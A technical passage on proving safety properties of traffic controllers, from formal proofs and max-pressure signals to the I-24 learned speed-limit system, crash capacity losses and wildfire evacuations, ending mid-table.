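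There is a proof that, over a finite period, if any controller can guarantee the requirement, a schedule fixed at the start can too. Measuring traffic along the way can still reduce delay, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it. The guarantee holds only if the number of arriving vehicles stays within the assumed maximum, and a fixed schedule can't adjust if more arrive.

The approach suits a road like the test road. If the controller works in one run of the cell transmission model with the highest inflow and the lowest outflow, it also works in every milder case. The approach is harder to apply to a network in which full streets block other traffic, because such a network isn't monotone. The controller would have to keep those streets from filling up.

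### Splitting a city into parts

Another way to handle a large city is to prove each part safe separately, using assume-guarantee contracts. The proof for each part shows that it meets its guarantees to its neighbours, assuming that they meet theirs.

Suppose a bridge carries traffic from a western district to an eastern one. The west guarantees to send at most 1,200 vehicles an hour, and the east guarantees to accept at least 1,200. The proof for the west uses the east's guarantee to show that the queue for the bridge stays short, and the proof for the east uses the west's to show that its streets don't fill up. The two proofs can rely on each other in this way if each guarantee for the next time step depends only on what has happened up to now. Splitting the network greatly reduces the number of boxes. Ten links with four ranges each give 1,048,576 boxes, while two districts of five links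 have 1,024 each.

According to Nour and Zaki, Kim and colleagues built controllers for parts of a network that are linked by contracts about supply and demand. Müller and colleagues used contracts to show that proofs about the components establish that the whole traffic system is safe. Contracts might also suit how governments divide responsibility, since Coogan and colleagues note that a state agency may run the ramp meters while a city runs the signals on nearby streets.

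A contract must hold in the worst case, so it is conservative. If the east can guarantee only 900 vehicles an hour because of one bad hour a month, the west's controller must always assume 900. If a crash blocks the bridge, the west's proof no longer holds, even though nothing in the west has changed.

### Proofs with a theorem prover

A theorem prover is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In *Towards Formal Verification of Freeway Traffic Control*, Mitsch, Loos and Platzer used one called KeYmaera, which handles systems that combine continuous motion with decisions by computers. KeYmaera keeps speeds and distances as symbols, so the result holds for all their permitted values.

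In their model, a traffic centre can issue a new speed limit at any time, and up to ε seconds pass before the car responds. They prove that the car never exceeds the limit after the point where it begins, provided that this point is at least

$$\frac{v_c^2 - v_s^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\,\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\, v_c\right)$$

ahead of the car. Here v_c is the car's speed, v_s the new limit, b the braking rate and A the maximum acceleration. The first term is the distance needed to brake. The second covers the worst case, in which the driver accelerates as hard as possible until the message arrives and then has to lose the extra speed.

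Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on the test road when the centre posts a limit of 60 km/h. If the driver may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² during a 2-second delay and then brakes at 2 m/s², the limit has to begin at least 210 metres ahead.

If the limit warns of an obstruction moving towards the car, the obstruction must be further away when the warning process starts. The required distance is multiplied by 1 + v_i/v_min, where v_i is the obstruction's speed and v_min is the car's minimum allowed speed. For a stop-and-go wave moving back at 20 km/h and a minimum speed of 60 km/h, the distance grows from 210 to 280 metres. Mitsch and colleagues also consider a wrong-way driver, for whom the distance can triple.

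The proof of the most complex version took 11,758 automatic steps and 453 manual interventions. The work also exposed a design flaw. Once a car was near an obstruction, the centre could keep replacing the limit with a new one that began closer to the car, which would have forced the driver to behave abnormally. The final version records whether it has already alerted a car.

The proof concerns one car on a straight road, with a driver who never deliberately breaks the limit. It leaves the cars ahead to a separate system, such as adaptive cruise control, and does not model flow, density or queues. Coogan and colleagues' traffic models track queues but do not cover collisions. An operator who wants to certify variable speed limits would need both kinds of proof.

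Theorem provers can also check traffic theory itself. Nour and Zaki mention that Rashid and colleagues defined the macroscopic traffic quantities in higher-order logic, a formal language that can express most ordinary mathematics. A prover can then confirm that the formula for the speed of a shock wave follows from the conservation of vehicles. The proof requires stating conditions that people tend to skip, such as that the densities on the two sides of the shock wave differ. The fundamental diagram would still be an assumption.

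### Max-pressure signals

In 2013 Pravin Varaiya published a theorem about signals that applies to networks of any size. His max-pressure controller compares the queues before and after each junction. The pressure of a signal phase is

$$\sum_{\text{movements with green}} c\,\big(x_{\text{up}} - x_{\text{down}}\big),$$

where c is the number of vehicles the movement can discharge per time step. The upstream queue is x_up, and x_down is the average of the queues on the next street, weighted by the share of drivers who will join each one. The controller gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

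Suppose 20 cars are waiting to go north onto a street where 5 are queueing, and 25 are waiting to go east onto a street where 22 are queueing. If each movement can discharge 10 cars per step, the pressures are 150 and 30. The northbound cars get green although their queue is shorter, because the eastbound cars would mostly move from one queue to another.

The theorem guarantees that average queues stay bounded if some fixed signal plan could serve the average demand with a little capacity to spare. The proof uses the sum of the squares of all the queues. When queues are long, running the phase with the highest pressure reduces this sum, on average, by more than new arrivals add to it, so the sum can't keep growing. The controller at each junction needs data only on nearby queues, discharge rates and turning shares, not on demand.

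However, Coogan and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes infinite room on every street. A queue could stay bounded and still average 200 cars on a street that holds 40. On a real road, those cars would block the junction behind them and might start a gridlock. The theorem also doesn't cover demand that no signal plan can serve, such as 4,500 vehicles an hour arriving at a closure that passes 4,000. Max-pressure control may still work well in both situations, but showing that would require other evidence.

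### What the proofs assume

| Proof | Inflow | Turning shares | Capacity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from temporal logic | Always within a given set | Constant | Fixed discharge rates and street lengths | Everyone stops at red |
| Ramp metering from temporal logic | Constant | Constant | Fixed | The ramp releases exactly the metered flow |
| Speed limits in KeYmaera | One car | None | None | The driver brakes when needed, after a limited delay |
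| Max-pressure signals | On average, less than the signals can serve | Known and stable on average | Known average discharge rates, unlimited queue space | Everyone stops at red |

The assumptions about inflow can be stricter than they look. In the five-link street network, up to 15 vehicles may arrive in each 15-second step on the main entry street, or up to 15 on each of two other streets, but never on the main street and the others in the same step. In real traffic, vehicles can arrive on all three at once. Coogan and Arcak assume a constant flow onto each ramp, so they explain that "forever" in their requirements may mean until rush hour ends.

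The street models also turn away vehicles that arrive when an entry street is full and stop counting them, so a controller could pass verification while a long queue builds up outside the network. Coogan and colleagues mention the better option of treating overflow as a separate state and requiring that the system never enter it.

Constant turning shares are a common assumption, and according to the ten-link study, observations support it. That may be true of averages over an hour, but the proof applies to every 15-second step. Suppose 20 cars leave a street in each step and each driver independently turns left or right with equal probability. Exactly 10 go each way in only 18 percent of steps. Even if the proof allows 5 to 15 left turns per step, there is still a 76 percent chance that at least one step in half an hour falls outside that range. Allowing 2 to 18 reduces that chance to about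 0.5 percent.

The verifier then has to check a half hour in which 18 of 20 drivers turn left in every step, which would never happen. Over the 2,400 cars, the share turning left would almost always be between 47 and 53 percent. Limiting the running total instead of each step would describe the drivers much better, but the finite model would need more boxes to keep track of the total.

Compliance matters most for speed limits. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, so a model can reasonably treat a signal as a valve. A posted limit works only to the extent that drivers follow it, so a verifier would have to allow for a range of responses.

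### Capacity drop and the cost of caution

None of these case studies includes a capacity drop, although the test road fails its specification if the drop exceeds 6.8 percent. Including one loosens the bounds.

Suppose the 1 km cell before the lane closure holds 38 to 45 vehicles, and up to 40 can pass the closure per tick. If that capacity is fixed, between 38 and 40 vehicles get through. If it drops by 10 percent when the cell holds more than 40 vehicles, only 36 get through in that case, so the range becomes 36 to 40, twice as wide.

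The calculation from two corners also stops being valid, because adding vehicles first raises the flow and then lowers it. With 38 vehicles in the cell, 38 get through, and with 45, only 36 do. The calculation misses the higher outflow at 40 vehicles, when all 40 get through. The verifier can restore a valid bound by splitting the box at 40 vehicles, or by letting the outflow take any value between 36 and 40.

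The simplest remedy for the test road is to assume an outflow of 3,600 vehicles an hour from the start. This is safe for the exit, because a lower outflow never shortens the queue. But the model then applies the loss even before traffic breaks down, so a ramp meter that prevents breakdown would appear to have no benefit.

Under a more cautious model, there may also be no controller that passes. Suppose some of the test road's 4,500 vehicles an hour come from a metered ramp with room for 50 waiting cars, and a second requirement is that the ramp queue must not spill onto the street. Over half an hour, the meter can hold back about 100 vehicles an hour. This reduces the inflow to 4,400, which is low enough to keep the exit clear if the capacity drop is 10 percent. If the model has to allow for a drop of 15 percent, the inflow must not exceed 4,280, and no metering policy can meet both requirements.

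This result doesn't show how often the meter would fail in practice. If the capacity drop at such closures averaged 8 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the meter would succeed about nine times in ten. Coogan and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees particularly appropriate for traffic management, and give the example of a road that stays uncongested with 95 percent probability. With such a guarantee, the operator could install the meter and state how likely it is to fail. But the guarantee requires a measured distribution of the capacity drop, while a worst-case proof needs only a limit on the drop's size.

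### Using a proof to restrict a learned controller

A proof of this kind can also apply to an AI controller whose inner workings nobody has verified. In Coogan and Arcak's method, the search produces a set of permitted metering rates for each state, and any rate in the set preserves the guarantee. They choose a rate well inside the set to leave some margin for error. A policy trained to reduce delay could choose the rate instead, with a filter, which computer scientists call a shield, that replaces any rate outside the set with a permitted one. The proof then depends only on the shield, so engineers could retrain the policy without repeating the proof.

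The shield has the same limits as the search that produced it. It covers only a handful of links, and it has no permitted rate if traffic enters a state with no winning strategy. Simpler output rules, like those on the learned speed limits on Interstate 24, are practical on a road of any length, but they only restrict what the signs may show and provide no proof of how traffic will respond.

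## A learned speed-limit controller on a working freeway

Since 8 March 2024, a learned control system has set speed limits on Interstate 24 southeast of Nashville, with output rules of this kind applied before drivers see the limits. It controls 67 gantries about half a mile apart, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call it the first field deployment of its type in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025). "Multi-agent" means that each gantry has its own controller and that the controllers learn to work together.

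The Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) had switched the signs on in June 2023 with a simpler, rule-based algorithm. Zhang and colleagues describe the limits as regulatory, meaning drivers are legally required to obey them. After the learned controller's first year, CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reported 70 million decisions. The 67 signs update every 30 seconds, which adds up to about that many decisions a year, so the figure shows only that the system kept running.

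In July 2025, Castro and Barbour's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* listed the system as in full-time use. Thunder 1320's *TDOT and DriveTN Advance Concession Agreement for I-24 Southeast Choice Lanes* reports plans for two toll lanes in each direction on the freeway, expected to open in 2035.

### How the policy chooses a limit

All the gantries use the same policy, which sets a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Its inputs are the speed and occupancy near the gantry, the same two readings for the next gantry upstream, and the limit just set for the next gantry downstream. The policy sets the limits one gantry at a time, starting with the one furthest downstream, so that they can step down towards a queue.

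Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch of freeway with eight signs and a busy on-ramp. The training penalised high limits in congestion. It rewarded high limits on a clear road and smooth slowdowns before a queue. The team expected low compliance on the real road, so they set the compliance rate in training at only 5 percent. More than 5 percent of drivers slow down in practice, because those who comply also slow the cars behind them.

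The simulator has the usual weaknesses of car-following models. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* found that the readings the policy received in simulation differed from those on the road by more than the road readings differed from one day to another. Before the launch, the team ran the policy on live data without letting it control the signs.

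Castro and Barbour write that the system now learns from real traffic, but Zhang and colleagues describe a policy trained in simulation. If the policy is still changing, any test of its performance applies only to the version tested.

### Four rules between the policy and the signs

Under the first rule, a sign may show at most 10 mph more than the next sign downstream, the maximum step in the US federal manual on traffic signs. Limits can rise by any amount from one sign to the next downstream. The software enforces the rule by removing forbidden limits from the policy's options, a technique called invalid action masking.

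Speed matching keeps the posted limit near the speed of traffic. If the policy chooses 30 mph, the software instead posts the measured speed, rounded up to the next multiple of 10. This limit can't go below 30 mph or break the 10 mph rule. The software also posts the rounded-up speed if the policy chooses 70 mph while occupancy is high.

Next, the software applies the maximum for each segment. This is 70 mph on most of the road but 65 or 55 mph in some places, and operators can lower it for roadworks.

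The last rule stops the limit from rising at one sign and dropping again at the next. If a sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours, the software lowers it to the higher of the two neighbouring limits.

The table shows seven invented signs in the order a driver passes them. Sign A has a maximum of 55 mph, and the others have a maximum of 70. The road is busy at sign G, and the sign after it shows 70. When masking removes the policy's first choice, the example assumes the policy takes the highest remaining limit. The calculation starts at G and works backwards.

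| Sign | Measured speed (mph) | Policy's first choice | After masking | After speed matching | After segment maximum | Posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| B | 62 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 47 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 19 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| E | 34 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| F | 22 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| G | 52 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

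The policy first chose limits that would have dropped from 70 to 30 mph between signs B and C, then jumped to 60 in the middle of the queue. The posted limits step down gradually and stay at 30 until the queue ends.

Anyone can check these rules for gaps without data on drivers. Speed matching does not change choices of 40, 50 or 60 mph, so a sign could in principle show 60 mph above traffic moving at 20 mph. If operators cut the maximum at one sign to 50 mph on a clear road, the sign before it would still show 70 mph, because masking comes before that cut is applied. The traffic centre's software should catch this when it checks the limits again before posting them.

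### How often the rules intervene

Zhang and colleagues analysed 34 million decisions from the first six months. The table shows the share of these decisions in which the policy's output reached the signs unchanged.

| | All gantries | Only gantries with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
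| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 98 percent excludes the gantries with lower maximum speed limits. The policy doesn't account for those maximums, so on a clear road it selects 70 mph there and the software corrects it every time.

The all-day figures also include nights and other quiet hours, when 70 mph is the obvious choice, so even a controller that always chose 70 mph would go unaltered for much of the day. In the eastbound rush hour, when the choice is harder, the software overrode more than one decision in eight even at the 70 mph gantries, mostly through speed matching. Because the paper counts masking as part of the policy, these figures don't show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without masking.

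### Did the signs warn drivers in time?

A better test is whether drivers see a warning before they reach slow traffic. Zhang and colleagues call a warning successful if a gantry shows 30 mph as a car passes and the car then drops below that speed before the next gantry. They used the Interstate 24 cameras to reconstruct speeds on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, then traced simulated cars through the reconstructed traffic.

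The learned controller gave the warning in 88.6 percent of the cases that needed one. The old rule-based algorithm, running in the background on the same data, would have given it in 74.4 percent. Only 1.6 percent of the learned controller's 30 mph warnings were false, meaning the car never slowed to within 10 mph of the limit.

The score depends heavily on the sensors. The controller scored 88.6 percent on the stricter test, but it would have scored 98 percent if judged by the same roadside radar it uses. It receives the radar readings as 90-second averages, and a stop-and-go wave moves about 500 metres in that time. Feeding it camera data instead raised the score on the stricter test to 94 percent without any change to the policy. An operator who wants fewer missed warnings might therefore do better to buy faster sensors than to retrain the policy.

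The controller also reacted to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old algorithm. Reports in the traffic centre's database came more than nine minutes after the congestion began. Some staff now treat a sudden change on the signs as a hint to check the cameras for a crash.

### Crashes before and after

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that the signs reduced the crash rate by 26 percent. The detailed results compare the year before the signs went live with the year after. The team counted a sign as active when its limit was below the maximum. For the year before, they ran old sensor data through the algorithm to see when the signs would have been active.

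| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26 percent appears to be the sum of the 14 percent and the 12 percent. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) uses 14 percent in its headline. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6 percent.

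Comparing active with inactive periods is reasonable, because the signs can't prevent crashes while they show the normal limit. But the comparison works only if the team sorted crashes the same way in both years. Moving about three crashes a month from "active" to "inactive" would produce the same pattern without any effect on safety. Chance could also explain it. Crashes during active periods fell from about 221 to 190 between the two years, and if crashes happen independently, a change at least that large would occur about one time in eight even if the signs had no effect.

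A before-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the signs from the effects of roadworks, weather, policing or an unusually bad year before the launch. And it provides little evidence about the learned policy, which ran for only about the last three and a half months of the second year.

Castro and Barbour say one of the main obstacles to the evaluation was that TDOT did not want to deprive the public of possible benefits. Turning the signs on one week and off the next would have addressed most of the obstacles they list.

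The best evidence so far comes from Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*. They used three other freeway sections around Nashville to predict how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the signs. There were 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14 percent fewer than the predicted 1,314. Crashes with only property damage were 3.8 percent below the prediction, which could easily be chance. They also report 18 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, but their table shows an increase, with 34 such crashes against a predicted 29, so one of the numbers must be wrong.

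Gu and Han found that secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell by 13.8 percent, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported a 50 percent fall. The signs probably prevent some rear-end crashes. But the 14 percent reflects the combined effect of the speed limits and the lane-closure signs, which went live on the same day, and it doesn't separate the effect of the learned policy from that of the old algorithm.

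### Delay

Gu and Han also found that delay per mile in peak hours rose by 9.8 percent eastbound and 41.4 percent westbound after the signs went live. Congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They suggest the signs' cautious settings may be partly responsible, but traffic also grew, and westbound travel times had already been rising by about three minutes a year.

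After more than a year of operation, two evaluations for the same agency disagreed on whether the corridor had saved drivers any time. Castro and Barbour report almost no change in travel times, with 8 percent more traffic. They estimate $4.98 in benefits for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han estimate $1.13. The higher figure includes savings from reduced delay and is based on a longer lifespan and a lower discount rate.

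### The same signs, different queues

The rules for the signs are easy to verify. With five possible limits, three neighbouring signs have only 125 combinations, so a program can check every one for bounces and for steps that are too large. Checking speed matching also requires a sensor reading, but none of these checks requires a model of traffic, so the results hold however people drive.

For the same reason, it can't limit how long a queue gets. Suppose the outflow from the test road's closure drops by 10 percent, so that after half an hour the queue extends 3.3 km back, past the exit. As soon as the lane closes, the operator posts 60 km/h on the 3 km of road before the exit. At that speed a driver needs 3 minutes to cover the stretch instead of 1.8, so the stretch holds 90 more cars that have not yet joined the queue. The table leaves out any signs that step the limit down to 60 km/h.

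| Speed drivers adopt under the 60 km/h signs (km/h) | Cars held back | Tail after 30 minutes (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 15 | 3.2 |
| 75 | 45 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 90 | 2.7 |

The signs show the same thing in every row, but the exit stays clear only if drivers slow to below 75 km/h. Proving that drivers will slow down requires a model of how they comply with the signs.

On Interstate 24, Gu and Han found that compliance was highest in the slow lane and lowest in the fast lane, and lower among morning commuters into Nashville than among drivers heading home. But the posted limits follow traffic speeds, so a driver stuck at 25 mph counts as obeying a 30 mph limit. These data don't show what the same driver would do if a 40 mph limit appeared over a clear road.

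The operators have largely given up this use of the signs. Zhang and colleagues explain that speed matching makes the limits easy to justify to motorists but rules out more exotic designs for dissolving waves. Limits that stay close to the current speed can warn drivers of a queue, but they can't hold back much traffic.

### The conflict monitor in a signal cabinet

Traffic signals have long had a safeguard independent of their control software. In North America, the cabinet beside a signalised junction contains a conflict monitor, separate from the signal controller. The monitor measures the voltages on the wires to the lamps and compares them with a list of movements that may safely have green together. If two conflicting greens stay on for more than about half a second, it overrides the controller and sets the lights flashing, whether the cause is a software error or a wiring fault.

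The rules on Interstate 24 are less independent. Most of them run in the same software package as the policy, and the second check at the traffic centre is also software. A speed sign also has no obvious safe state, since a blank sign doesn't warn drivers of the queue ahead.

A conflict monitor eliminates a known cause of crashes by preventing conflicting greens, which send cars directly into each other's path. It can't stop drivers from running red lights, and it does nothing about queues. A 20 mph step in the speed limit is a much less direct cause of crashes, because its effect depends on how drivers brake.

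### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to be used as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. A controller that warns drivers about queues would probably qualify. The case is less clear for software that only adjusts signal timings to save fuel.

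The duties for this category were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Providers will then have to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and make the system appropriately accurate and robust. Providers of road traffic systems can assess their own compliance without an outside body.

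Output rules and decision logs like those on Interstate 24 would help a provider meet several of these duties. The Act does not require a proof based on a model of traffic, or a bound on queues or crashes.

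## Crashes and evacuations

In most calculations for the test road so far, one of three lanes closed and the other two kept most of their capacity. When a crash blocks a lane, the other two lose much more capacity. In an evacuation, the number of cars, the roads they take and the roads still open can all differ from the traffic model's assumptions.

### What a crash leaves of the road

When a crash blocks one lane of three, only 49 percent of the capacity remains, according to the Highway Capacity Manual. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Guide for Highway Capacity and Operations Analysis* reproduces this figure from the manual's 2010 edition and adds an equivalent one, that each open lane carries 74 percent of its usual flow. Drivers in the blocked lane have to merge into the others at low speed, and drivers in the open lanes slow down to look.

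On the test road, 49 percent of capacity is 2,940 vehicles an hour. The queue then has a density of 360 − 2,940/20 = 213 vehicles per kilometre, and its tail moves at

$$s = \frac{2{,}940 - 4{,}500}{213 - 45} \approx -9.3 \ \text{km/h}.$$

After 30 minutes the tail is 4.6 km upstream of the crash. It passes the exit after 19 minutes.

The manual's figure is close to a much older one. A study by Goolsby, from around 1970, found that blocking one lane of three halves the flow, and the National Academies' *Guidelines for Quantifying Benefits of Traffic Incident Management Strategies* lists this as a common rule of thumb. Two later studies found a larger loss. *Characterization of Accident Capacity Reduction* (Qin and Smith, 2001) found that an average of 37 percent of capacity remained after crashes in the Hampton Roads region of Virginia. *Capacity Reductions at Incidents Sites on Motorways*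 (Knoop, Hoogendoorn and Adams, 2009) found an average of 36 percent on Dutch motorways, where each open lane carried 54 percent of its normal flow. On the test road, that would mean one car every 3.3 seconds instead of every 1.8.

| One lane of three blocked | Capacity left | Outflow (veh/h) | Tail after 30 minutes (km) | Tail reaches the exit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open lanes keep full capacity | 67% | 4,000 | 2.2 | 41 min |
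| Highway Capacity Manual | 49% | 2,940 | 4.6 | 19 min |
| Virginia, average | 37% | 2,220 | 5.6 | 16 min |
| Netherlands, average | 36% | 2,160 | 5.7 | 16 min |
| Netherlands, one standard deviation lower | 22% | 1,320 | 6.4 | 14 min |

The Dutch figures may slightly overstate the road's remaining capacity. Knoop and colleagues compare the outflow with the normal discharge of a queue at the same place, which is less than full capacity if there is a capacity drop. With a normal drop of 10 percent, their average would give the test road a remaining capacity of 1,944 vehicles an hour.

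The manual can also be too pessimistic. *Incident Capacity Reduction on Four-lane Freeways Using Real World Data* (2015) found that 70 percent of capacity remained when an incident blocked one of four lanes, whereas the manual gives 58 percent. A handbook average can be wrong in either direction, so a verifier can't use it as a bound.

Knoop and colleagues selected 90 queues from over 55,000 incidents, and only 21 of those queues were behind crashes that blocked one lane of three. They required a queue at the crash site and a closure of at least 30 minutes, so the sample excludes crashes that the police cleared in ten minutes, which may have been less disruptive while they lasted. The method also tends to pick up severe cases, because a crash that removes more capacity is more likely to cause a queue, but they found this bias negligible for blocked lanes.

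If an engineer uses the lowest outflow measured in 21 crashes as the worst case, there is a 1 in 22 chance that the next comparable crash will have an even lower outflow. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require data from 99 such crashes.

Crashes also slow traffic in lanes they don't block. Knoop and colleagues found queues on the opposite side of the motorway, where drivers slowed to look across the barrier and outflow fell to 69 percent of normal. Outflow fell to 72 percent behind incidents on the hard shoulder. If the opposite side of the test road also carries 4,500 vehicles an hour, its outflow falls to 4,140, and a queue grows to 1.7 km in half an hour. Only 7 percent of the incidents they checked caused such a queue on the other side, so most crashes have a milder effect there. A traffic model that treats the two directions as separate roads omits this effect.

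### How long the lane stays blocked

When the lane reopens, drivers at the front of the queue speed up first, and the recovery spreads back at 20 km/h, reaching the exit after 9 minutes. To keep the queue from reaching the exit, the police have to clear the lane within about 10 minutes of the crash, assuming the manual's outflow, or about 7 minutes, assuming the Dutch average.

How long an incident disrupts traffic varies enormously, as the debris and the severe crash on Interstate 24 showed. *Traffic Incidents*, guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation, describes simulations that draw each incident's duration from a normal distribution. That choice probably understates the longest closures, because many studies have found that incident durations follow a skewed distribution with a long tail.

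Suppose closure durations follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape, with a median of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.7 on the natural-log scale. About 2.4 percent of closures then last more than two hours, and only about 6 percent end within 10 minutes. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation in minutes would put 0.4 percent of closures above two hours and give about 10 percent a negative duration.

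Long closures matter so much because delay grows with the square of their length. If the crash blocks the test road's lane for half an hour, 780 vehicles are waiting when it reopens, and they take another 31 minutes to clear. The total delay is about 400 vehicle-hours. If the lane stays blocked for an hour, the queue takes twice as long to clear and the total delay rises to about 1,600 vehicle-hours.

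Traffic flow past a crash can also fall further when emergency services arrive. In an example by Knoop and colleagues, they find one lane blocked and close a second to work safely, which leaves about 18 percent of the normal outflow. Shortening that phase by a minute cuts total delay by about 100 vehicle-hours, whereas arriving a minute sooner cuts it by about 70. Arriving sooner would matter more to an operator who wants to keep the queue from reaching the upstream exit, because with the Dutch average outflow, nothing that happens at the crash after the first 7 minutes can prevent that.

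TxDOT uses a mix of incidents in which 75 percent close only the shoulder and about 20 percent close one lane. A simulation that draws incidents independently from a mix like this provides little information about a day when many roads lose capacity for the same reason.

### Robotaxis at dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the street, some at junctions, and added to the congestion until the company suspended its service.

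Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm what the cars have detected. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. The company also said its cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most encounters apparently went well.

The cars caused trouble because they stalled together. If a district had 100 robotaxis, each with a 1 percent chance of blocking a lane at any given moment, and they stalled independently, the chance of ten or more blocking lanes at once would be less than one in ten million. That calculation does not apply if they all depend on the same remote staff and a power cut makes them all request help. The power cut had also disabled the traffic signals, so the junctions had lost capacity before the first car stopped.

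Stopping to ask is a sensible precaution for one car, but many cars can do it in different places at the same moment. For a traffic certificate, each stop counts as an incident, and the verifier needs a limit on how many can happen at once.

### Whether evacuees drive differently

Evacuees may be frightened, unfamiliar with the route and driving a car full of belongings, perhaps with a trailer. If these conditions change the speed they choose at a given density, the fundamental diagram changes too.

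The measured changes in traffic during evacuations are fairly small. Dixit and Wolshon found that road capacity in US hurricane evacuations was 10 to 16 percent lower than in ordinary traffic. *The analysis of traffic data of wildfire evacuation* (Rohaert, Janfeshanaraghi and colleagues, 2023) cites this result and an earlier study of the 2019 Kincade Fire in California. During that fire, capacity fell by about 5 percent, and drivers went about 3.5 km/h slower than usual at the same density.

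Rohaert and colleagues then studied the 2020 Glass Fire, using data from 25 detector stations on US Highway 101. They compared three days of the evacuation with the same weekdays in three earlier weeks. Capacity was 1.9 or 3.1 percent lower during the evacuation, depending on how they smoothed the data. Their discussion section instead gives 2.1 and 4.7 percent, but the fall is small in either case.

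With a planned closure, the test road's limit of 6.8 percent would still hold under the loss measured in either wildfire, but not under the loss measured in hurricanes.

The Glass Fire figures are limited evidence about evacuees. During the evacuation, the highway carried an average of 22,295 vehicles a day, compared with 22,140 to 22,690 in the ordinary weeks. The fire stayed east of the road, and Rohaert and colleagues think that most of the traffic was ordinary. Vehicle lengths also hardly changed, whereas they did change during the Kincade Fire, when the evacuation zones lay on both sides of the highway. Even the Kincade Fire measurements mix evacuees with other drivers.

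The Glass Fire data also included little heavy congestion, with 98.6 percent of the points below 20 vehicles per kilometre per lane. Rohaert and colleagues gave the rare dense points more weight so that the curves would fit them, but the curves are still based on few observations at high densities.

Smoke could have a much larger effect. In an experiment by Wetterberg, Ronchi and Wahlqvist, published in 2021, people drove through virtual smoke and slowed down as it thickened. To roughly estimate the effect on capacity, we can suppose that drivers never go too fast to stop within the distance they can see, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², and otherwise keep the same gaps as on the test road.

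| Visibility (m) | Highest speed (km/h) | Capacity per lane (veh/h) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | 1,780 | 11% |
| 20 | 31 | 1,450 | 27% |
| 10 | 18 | 1,140 | 43% |

Real drivers may take more risk than this with a fire behind them, or may stop altogether. Nobody seems to have measured the flow on a real road in such smoke, and the detectors on US 101 were too far from the fire to measure it.

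### Pacific Palisades, January 2025

A traffic model also needs as inputs the number of cars that will arrive, which way they will turn and which roads are open. All three changed within a few hours on 7 January 2025, when a wildfire destroyed much of Pacific Palisades, a hillside district of Los Angeles.

The district has few ways out. An Associated Press analysis, *Homes were burning and roads jammed before evacuation order for Palisades Fire* (Boone, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), describes only two paved roads out of the district's Highlands neighbourhood. One was a narrow emergency route that flames soon overran. The other leads down to Sunset Boulevard, the main road through the district.

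Residents began leaving before the first evacuation order. One family left at 11:03, and the order came at 12:07, when the roads were already jammed. A model that started the evacuation at the order would have started it more than an hour late.

INRIX's *Learning from the Palisades Fire*, a post by the company that supplied the traffic data, gives results from researchers at the University of Maryland. Between noon and one o'clock, 59 percent more vehicles than normal were leaving the district. Of these, 43 percent tried to leave by Sunset Boulevard, compared with 26 percent on an ordinary day. Multiplying the two increases gives

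$$1.59 \times \frac{43}{26} \approx 2.6,$$

so about 2.6 times the usual number of vehicles headed for Sunset. The change of route contributed slightly more to this than the extra departures did. A model with the right number of cars but the usual turning shares would have missed over half the problem.

The roads also changed. University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups* (2026) explains that fire blocked the coast road to the west, so drivers who had reached the ocean had to turn back south-east. The Los Angeles Fire Department's internal *Palisades Fire After-Action Review Report* found that firefighters had set up their staging area in the evacuation route. Standard traffic models keep cars out of oncoming lanes, but the report also describes cars that filled both the northbound and southbound lanes of Palisades Drive and kept fire engines from getting up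 the hill.

The accounts differ on when traffic stopped. The LAPD's *2025 Palisades Fire After-Action Report* (2025) describes a standstill on Sunset Boulevard by about 11:30.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
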